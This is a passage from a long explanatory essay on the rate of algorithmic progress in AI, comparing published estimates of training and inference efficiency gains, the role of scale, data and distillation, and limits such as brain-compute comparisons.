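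Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the requirement would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it costs more to use at a similar price per token. Part of the reduction in training compute came from using more compute at inference.

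Inefficient models can also make catching up look too fast. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, according to outside estimates. Nobody had invented a large improvement in that week. Yet the compute needed to reach that level appears to fall about 30,000-fold a year, and still more than 3,000-fold if Grok 3 is excluded. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 followed Grok 4 by about a month and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold fall, or about 244 million-fold.

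One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had caused the high overall estimate. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still considered the method unreliable because results varied widely between levels. Yet their forecasts for the following year were 20-fold (Scher's central figure) and about 13-fold (the critic's) for the fall in the requirement for one high score. They disagreed more about how much of the fall to attribute to better software than about its size.

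### Missing compute and tuned scores

The fixed-level method is especially sensitive to errors in the compute figures because it selects the model with the lowest recorded compute, and that figure may be lowest only because it is an underestimate. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold a year, partly because the entries for two models were wrong.

OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but Scher left it out because outsiders had no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have lowered the starting point and made the later fall in compute less steep.

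Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning system, biases estimates of the rate in both directions. The halving time of 8.4 months covers only pretraining, so it leaves out everything developers have since learned about post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a guide to its work on the subject, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, with a gain of roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. Estimates based on benchmarks capture some of this improvement, but their compute figures mostly leave out post-training, so a developer who moves compute from pretraining to post-training can appear to have used less.

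Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Both make newer models look better on tests than they are at other work. Epoch AI regards this as a reason to doubt the fastest estimates only slightly more, because models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

### Inference prices

All these rates are for training. For running finished models, the best public evidence is the prices companies charge. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a low price per token gives a model no advantage if it needs many more tokens.

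The main analysis fitted an equation linking cost to score and date, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

Prices fall because of competition and better chips as well as better algorithms. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with downloadable weights, which any company can host and which therefore sell at low margins. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold a year on mathematics. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware left annual algorithmic gains of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. This adjustment assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. In the source they cite, however, performance per dollar rises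 30% a year, a factor of only 1.3. With that figure, the gains would be about 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold.

The choice of models affects the estimate much more than this correction does. When they included all the downloadable models, the cost of a fixed GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, no faster than hardware alone would explain. They attribute this to the many developers who optimize for speed or for abilities that the benchmark does not measure. The rate also varied with the score. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

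Developers can also reduce inference compute by using more training compute, for example by training a small model for longer until it matches a larger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

At a constant price, performance on GPQA rose about half as fast as it did without a price limit. The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Much of the progress on GPQA therefore came from spending more on each answer.

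### When laboratories differ in software quality

The fitted equations for ImageNet and for pretraining loss assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that software quality differs between laboratories, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on the quality of their software.

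If laboratories with better software see less need for large amounts of data, models trained on more data will tend to have worse software, and the fit will underestimate β, the benefit of data. The estimated halving time is proportional to β, so it will be too short, and progress will look faster than it is. If the laboratories with the best software also gather the most data, the fit will overestimate β, and progress will look slower than it is.

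Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and data sizes from the 2024 language-model study, and set the true improvement rate at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on the size of the assumed differences between laboratories.

Some evidence suggests that the real error could be large. In controlled experiments, which use the same software for every run, β is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. Whitfill's first guess is that the study may have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine. The halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and the yearly gain only about 1.1-fold. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepted that the objection could be devastating.

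But a ninefold correction is probably too large. The study's preferred equation leaves out E, the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove. Without E, the total loss appears to respond only weakly to extra data, which alone makes β small. The loss also appears to respond more weakly to the date, so β_year shrinks in about the same proportion and the ratio that determines the halving time hardly changes. Ho's team reported that leaving out E made little practical difference to the halving time. The general objection still stands, and nobody knows the direction of the error.

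Estimating the effect of compute within one family of models, as Ho and colleagues did with Llama, avoids part of the problem because all the models share the same software. Whitfill suggests two other remedies, which are to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or to look for historical events that changed how much compute laboratories used but not how good their software was.

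### The estimates in one unit

The table gives each estimate as a yearly algorithmic gain. A halving time of T months equals a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. One row comes from an analysis by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025), who related compute to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The table converts their result from the growth rate that Tadepalli reports.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval | Halving time (months) |
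|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining to AlexNet's score, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet record | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) | 9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, first version | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 8.4 |
| Same study, conference version | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3.9 | 2.1–12 (90%) | 6.1 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 3.6 | 2–37 (95%) | 6.5 |
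| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 | 1–50 (range) | 4.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best software | 9 | 3–40 (range) | 3.8 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 (across levels) | 3.0 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57 | As above | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference, GPQA, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) | 7.1 |

Much of the spread comes from comparing estimates that measure different things. The estimates from the ImageNet record, pretraining loss and inference prices lie between about 2.5 and 4. Retraining to match AlexNet, an easy target, gives 1.7. Estimates based on broad sets of recent benchmarks, which include some of the benefit of post-training, are between 6 and 9. Only the catch-up estimates are higher. Some of the difference between older and newer estimates may also be a real acceleration, because the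 studies cover different periods and Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

In February 2026, writing for Epoch AI, Ho put the current rate at about 10-fold a year once all training compute is counted, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. This is a judgment based partly on quite different methods all finding rapid progress, and partly on comparisons between individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimated that this corresponds to a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, but called the evidence for the overall rate shoddy. Scher's overall judgment for catching up was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

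Tadepalli's newer estimate, published in October 2026, is much lower, at about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.5 to 7.5). It is a weighted average of existing estimates. Half the weight goes to the inference result for GPQA, and the rest is divided equally among the ImageNet estimate, the 8.4-month estimate for pretraining, and an estimate of only 1.1-fold a year for training improvements that work equally well at any scale. Without that last estimate, the average would be about threefold. Tadepalli emphasized inference because the paper concerns how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, whereas Ho was estimating the compute needed to train a model.

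## How much of the gain comes from scale and data

The language model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, which was released in 2019. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year over that period, which is Ho's best guess for the current rate, it would have increased about a millionfold. Yet the two models work in much the same way, as Epoch AI points out, and it is hard to see which inventions could account for such a large gain. Some inventions may save more compute the larger the training run is, which would explain part of it. Better training data explains another part. The owner of an older or smaller machine could not necessarily have benefited from either.

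### How one invention can look like steady progress

On a graph of capability against training compute, if a new method's line is steeper than the old one's, its algorithmic gain depends on the compute budget. The gain is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which widens as the budget grows.

Suppose an invention cuts the compute needed for a 10^18 FLOP training run fivefold, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^23 FLOP the saving is 160-fold. The largest training budgets have grown about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 19 months, using the rate adopted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who compares each year's largest model with the old method will therefore find that efficiency doubles every 19 months, even if nobody invents anything else.

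The apparent rate also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach's team considers a series of modern transformers that grow every year but keep the same design. All of them use a mixture of experts, which divides a network into many parts and activates only a few for each token. Their efficiency relative to the main type of language model before the transformer rises by about 63% a year. Compared with transformers that differ only in lacking the mixture of experts, they remain twice as efficient throughout, so the growth rate is zero.

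In principle, a large collection of models can separate the effects of scale and time, because it includes small models from later years. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* used this point to defend the 8.4-month halving time, but conceded that the estimate is very noisy.

### Small gains in small networks

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual inventions. They built a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These were very weak models, since a model at that loss gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

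Most of the inventions saved little compute. A modern optimizer, AdamW, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87 compared with a simpler one. Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each processing step instead of after it saved about as much. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions, 1.17 for a newer activation function (the rule that determines how strongly each unit responds), and less than 1.05 for changes to the learning-rate schedule.

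The gains also overlapped. When the researchers restored four old components at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the increases measured separately multiply to 3.43. The old components apparently worked better together than each did alone in an otherwise modern network. Combining the savings that developers report for single inventions will therefore exaggerate the total, especially since papers that introduce an invention tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it.

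Going all the way from a pre-transformer network to the modern one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at this scale. Gundlach's team estimated from other studies that inventions they had not tested would multiply that gain by less than 10, which would keep the total below a factor of 100.

### Two inventions that matter more at large scale

The older network in these tests was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. The researchers trained both types at a range of sizes, with the transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16. Inventions after the first transformer hardly changed the slope.

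The other invention was a corrected rule for dividing a training budget between network size and the amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger network. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. A developer with 100 times as much compute would use a network 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much text under the 2020 rule, but ten times as much of each under the Chinchilla rule.

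According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, this correction saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree, but cuts the compute needed about sevenfold at 10^23. Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted for two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the researchers take as the frontier in 2025, the projected total gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold. The change to the first transformers accounts for a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction for almost 10, and everything else for about 2.5. For 2012 to 2023, the period of the 22,000-fold estimate, the total is 6,930-fold. In the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of this gain, measured in doublings,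 to inventions whose benefit grows with scale.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

These totals depend on extending two fitted curves far beyond the experiments. With C for training compute in FLOP, the curves are

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the losses equal gives the transformer's advantage when it uses C FLOP:

gain ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.39

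Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The formula gives a gain of 6 at 10^15 FLOP, 90 at 10^18 and 7,900 at 10^23.

According to Epoch AI, the largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. Extrapolating to a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP therefore covers five orders of magnitude. An LSTM would need about 8 × 10^26 FLOP to match that transformer, nearly ten orders of magnitude more than any LSTM in the experiment used. Even the 26-fold figure seems to go slightly beyond the data, since an LSTM would need almost 10^18 FLOP to match the transformer at that point.

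Small errors in the slopes grow over such distances. The researchers estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold for 2023, then varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they let the whole curve move. The first range is more informative because the second includes curves that contradict the experiments.

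The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned the learning rate for each type of network and found that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one, but better settings might still narrow the gap with transformers. As a precedent, they note that researchers thought for years that the simpler optimizer was much worse for transformers, until a 2025 study found that very small batches of text nearly removed the difference.

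Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether a network's design affects how quickly it improves with scale. A study of speech models found, as Gundlach's did, that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Two others, on different tasks and designs, found that design made little or no difference to how quickly networks improve with more data.

Agreement with the 22,000-fold estimate adds little support, because that estimate's 95% interval corresponds to anything from about 350-fold to more than 100 million-fold over ten years. Byrnes also notes that the match is too close. If two inventions explain nearly all of the gain, almost none is left for those that Gundlach's team omitted, such as methods for handling long passages. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the size of the advantage at 10^23 FLOP could be wrong by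 a factor of ten.

### What better data contributes

All the networks in these experiments learned from the same collection of web pages, so the results exclude any benefit from better text. According to Epoch AI, the best argument for the importance of data comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that most so-called algorithmic progress is really data progress. Developers once trained models on almost unfiltered web pages, but now they use heavily processed and often synthetic text (written by other models), chosen to suit the tasks used to evaluate the model. Millidge's evidence includes the Phi models, which do well for their size after training on such text, and the money that companies spend on data. Surge AI, which sells human-made training examples, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

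Companies' spending on data shows that they expect it to help, but doesn't measure how much it helps. *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes what is in effect a swap experiment. The experimenters took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of old and new recipes and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable.

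With budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP, the newest training text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest training recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Measured in doublings, data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of these two savings. Switching from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 cut compute about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold expected if the two savings were independent. The compute savings therefore overlap, although the article describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. It bases this on benchmark scores, where adding the separate effects explained 88% of the variation.

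The result depends on the choice of test. Training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, gave worse results than training on the much smaller collection from 2019, probably because such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions in English. On a programming test, the Pile could have done better than the smaller collection.

Data filtering may also account for less of the gain in larger models. Bad text wastes a larger share of a small network's limited capacity. A large network can absorb more of it, and strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study that found filtering helps at small scale, but using all the text works best with enough compute. If so, filtering helps owners of small machines most, unlike the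 transformer, which helps more at larger scale.

Data explains some of the measured rates better than others. The 8.4-month halving time comes from losses on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes notes that better training data improves those losses only slightly. Estimates from benchmarks are more sensitive to data, and they also show faster progress. Epoch AI adds that models improved considerably in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

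### Distillation and compute spent elsewhere

Some of the best training data comes from other models. In distillation, a small "student" model can learn from text that a larger "teacher" model writes or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the student can learn from them that "Canberra" is the best continuation and that "Sydney" is a more plausible wrong answer than "banana".

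DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. In the historical record, this looks like a 33-fold gain, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute, someone who starts with neither model needs 103 units to produce DistilBERT. If ten such students share the teacher, the total is 130 units, or 13 for each student, and the gain is about eightfold.

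Anyone who can download the teacher model or its output doesn't have to repeat the compute used to train it. That compute still matters a lot when judging what older hardware could have done. A computer from 2018 could have trained DistilBERT quickly, but only after another computer had done 33 times as much work to train the teacher. The same holds for synthetic text, and to some extent for filtered text when a large model helped choose it, as in the nanochat comparison. Part of the measured gain therefore depends on compute used elsewhere.

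Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason that running a model of a given quality becomes about three times cheaper every year. A commenter objected that distillation should produce a single jump, and that once every small model has a teacher, small and large models should improve at the same pace. Byrnes replied that this continuing improvement lowers the cost. If a better teacher lets a student with 40 billion parameters match an older student with 100 billion, that level of performance becomes cheaper even though the technique is the same. The commenter largely accepted this. On this account, the price would stop falling soon after developers stopped training better teachers.

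Distillation is unlikely to explain all the estimates of fast progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies still found very rapid progress after trying to exclude distilled models and those trained on synthetic data.

### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five kinds, most of which are not steady yearly gains in training efficiency.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
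|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Mixtures of experts, better optimizers | Under tenfold since 2018, apart from a properly configured transformer |
| Longer passages | Ways of comparing distant words with less memory | Important, but not quantified |
| Optimization for particular hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but not quantified |
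| Changes that efficiency does not describe | Reasoning, learning from human feedback, images, tools | None |

He reaches tenfold by allowing up to threefold for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5-fold in total for five of the inventions Gundlach's team examined, and twofold for newer ones. These multiply to nine, which he rounds up. The gain amounts to about 30% a year.

That is much less than the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that the rate was probably about fourfold a year. He described a stream of "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and an occasional one of about 10. A fourfold annual gain compounds to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes finds even 3,000-fold implausible for a period in which everyone was already using transformers.

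He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company doubles its chips, and the share of peak speed it achieves falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then bring the share back to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold software gain on top of the twofold growth in hardware, it seems to have made threefold progress, but it is doing only twice as many useful operations as before.

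One commenter pointed out that Amodei's figure was for 2025, not for all seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had become much faster, since the easiest improvements should have come first. Other commenters thought it could have, because many more people now work on the problem.

Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's experiments did not cover, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gives about a twofold gain. One of the researchers replied that they had deliberately stopped at mid-2023, the end of the period they were trying to explain. The same commenter gave figures showing that large training runs achieved between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed from 2019 to 2025, with no strong upward trend. These figures support Byrnes's view that much optimization work only keeps up with new hardware.

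The commenter also compared three families of models that did not use distillation. Gopher, which DeepMind built in 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of unpublished methods. Byrnes thought data was an equally good explanation, since Gopher's training collection had 2.1 terabytes of books and the others' had about 0.1. Either way, the advantage was not available to everyone with the same hardware.

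Evidence from Anthropic in late 2026 supports part of Amodei's position. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that this total includes post-training, though a reply there suggests that the largest models probably used more. If the larger models helped train the smaller ones, the smaller models' totals leave out some of the compute behind them. The figures show that compute growth alone cannot explain the latest progress, but they don't establish a rate of fourfold a year or separate algorithms from data.

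### What a smaller machine could have used

Forethought recalculated the 21,400-fold gain as if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 would then have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that smaller gain would still have come from the transformer. Mixtures of experts may further widen the gap between small and large training runs. Gundlach's team credited them with a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20-fold at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

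The fitted curves give a rough estimate of how large the gain from the transformer would be on particular machines. The speeds in the table are assumptions, and the last two gains are extrapolations.

| Machine | Length of run | FLOP | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Pentium III, 300 million operations per second | 1 year | 10^16 | 15 |
| Laptop, 10 trillion operations per second | 1 month | 2.6 × 10^19 | 320 |
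| Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed | 1 year | 10^23 | 7,900 |

The old computer thus had some latent capability of this kind, but far less than the 7,900-fold figure suggests. The laptop would take about 300 years to perform 10^23 operations, so a gain that appears only at that scale is latent in a data center but not in the laptop. The Chinchilla correction, for instance, would save only a few percent on a month-long laptop run.

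Some training methods may not work at all on models below a certain size. Reasoning models learn partly by trying problems and repeating whatever led to a correct answer, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to repeat. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends strongly on scale, though no experiment has measured the relationship. Epoch AI suspects that such training would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

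Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a way for a company to check how much of its measured gain depends on growing compute budgets, and illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3. The company then trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that one, the gain on the old budget is 2.5.

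This is equivalent to Christiano's chess match on old hardware. Davidson expects the correction to be small for companies that measure their progress every few months, because their budgets grow little in that time. It is much larger when comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM, because budgets grew by several orders of magnitude between the two.

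## Estimating how much improvement remains

Researchers estimate the remaining improvement by extending past trends, looking for limits that no program can exceed, comparing computers with the human brain, or checking how much small models can already do on cheap hardware. They cannot run a swap experiment on a machine built this year, because the later program does not exist yet. Their estimates range from a factor of about three to a factor of a trillion or more, so they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

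### Extending past trends

The simplest forecast assumes that software will keep improving at a rate measured in the past. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make such a forecast for the whole industry in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending and threefold from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to ten. Only the algorithmic gain applies to a machine someone already owns. Threefold is faster than the image-recognition studies they cite found, but it fits the estimates for language models.

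| Basis | Gain per year | Gain after five years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's possible correction for selection bias | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 | 98 | 2.0 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3 | 243 | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 7,800 | 3.9 |
| Ho's judgment, counting all training compute | 10 | 100,000 | 5.0 |

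If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a job that now takes a computer a year would take a day and a half after five years.

We can't predict from these rates where progress will stop. Growth toward a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it starts to flatten. At threefold a year, software would reach its limit in about four years if only a 100-fold gain remained, and in about 25 years if a trillion-fold gain remained. Genewein and colleagues think the trend might last until at least the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their natural limits by then.

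The owner of a fixed machine cannot count on the same pace, because some of the past gains appeared only in larger training runs.

### Limits that no program can pass

Large training runs between 2019 and 2025 achieved 30 to 55% of their chips' peak speed, so perfect coordination would have made them 1.8 to 3.3 times faster. Using fewer bits per number also saves time, but each number needs at least one bit. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, going from eight bits to one makes a run eight times faster. A run that uses 8-bit numbers at 30% of peak speed could therefore become at most about 27 times faster with both improvements, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

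The practical gain is smaller because a chip needs suitable circuits to benefit from one-bit arithmetic, and a network that uses such low-precision numbers usually has to be larger to perform equally well. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that engineers who have already spent many months optimizing a program for its hardware might still find a threefold gain.

These ceilings limit how fast a chip performs operations, but a better algorithm may need fewer of them. Mathematicians have proved a minimum for some tasks, such as sorting by comparison and multiplying matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each requires reading all 2n² entries. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, so for matrices with 10,000 rows it does about 10,000 times as much work as the proven minimum. Nobody knows how much of that gap a practical method could close.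 No useful minimum is known for learning a language or doing science.

Very slow machines run into simpler limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has said that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind onto a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He would not be surprised if human programmers eventually did the same on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after centuries of work. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that the 286 is too slow and has too little memory. Video at 640 × 480 pixels and 30 frames per second contains 9.2 million pixels per second, while a 286 executed only a few million instructions per second. A program could use smaller or fewer images, so this argument rules out ordinary eyesight but not thought. Memory is the more serious obstacle, because the processor can address only 16 megabytes,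 and Byrnes doubts that a mind could store enough knowledge of the world in that space. In chess and digit recognition, too, the slowest machines gained the least from better software.

Physics also limits the energy efficiency of computing. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures per 8-bit operation and calculates a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. That leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, but none of it is latent in existing machines, because the energy a finished chip uses per operation depends mostly on its circuits.

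### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible with some finite amount of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much. The estimate he takes most seriously starts from the synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

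Carlsmith also scaled up from the computation needed to imitate parts of the retina and visual cortex, and derived an upper limit from the brain's energy use. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. An H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15. If he is right, one such chip may be fast enough to run a human-level mind, though nobody has the software to do it.

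Running a mind takes much less computation than training one. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP while growing up. Forethought uses the round figure 10^24. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit Kaplan gives for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, used about 100 times as much computation as a human upbringing, or from 2 to 16,000 times as much across Carlsmith's range.

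The difference in data is larger. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million, whereas Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens. People also learn by seeing and doing, so the 100,000-fold difference overstates how much more efficiently they learn.

The 100-fold difference in compute is also not strictly an algorithmic gain, because models and people do not perform equally. Current models know far more facts than any 20-year-old. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical proofs and hundreds of software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. If a model does more than a person, it wastes less compute than the comparison suggests.

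A common objection is that the childhood figure leaves out evolution. Critics argue that a newborn's brain contains finely tuned machinery that took millions of lifetimes to develop, and that a computer starting from random numbers would have to make up for lacking it. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the genome is too small to hold much machinery. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Byrnes adds that brains shaped by life on the savanna went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change of design.

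However, a short program can take a long search to find. Evolution may have needed an enormous number of trials to arrive at a short list of settings. Anyone who learned those settings could use them on an existing machine without repeating the search. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect a long wait for the right software than to think the hardware is inadequate.

Carlsmith warns that counting operations can miss the real bottleneck, which is often memory and the speed of moving data. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store its connection strengths, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. Carlsmith's experts may also have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

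Byrnes thinks the estimates are too high because they assume that a computer would imitate nerve cells instead of doing the same job its own way. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares this to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. A later addition gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful imitation of it struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes takes 10^14 FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit for a human-level mind, about the speed he gives for the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

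The memory estimate is the weaker part of his case. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read 100 times a second. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized thousands of books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 24 gigabytes can hold. He still kept his estimate of a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming PC is enough. Jacob Cannell, whom he consulted, thought training such a mind would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory.

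### Small models on a gaming card

Small language models give evidence that does not depend on theories of the brain. A graphics card's memory limits the size of the models it can run, so any improvement at a given size and speed has to come from software and data. In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on an RTX 5090, a gaming card costing less than $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small ones were 6 to 12 months behind. Its data include these pairs, with scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

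| Small model | Score | Earlier leading model | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, April 2024 | 33% | GPT-4, June 2023 | 31% | 10 months |
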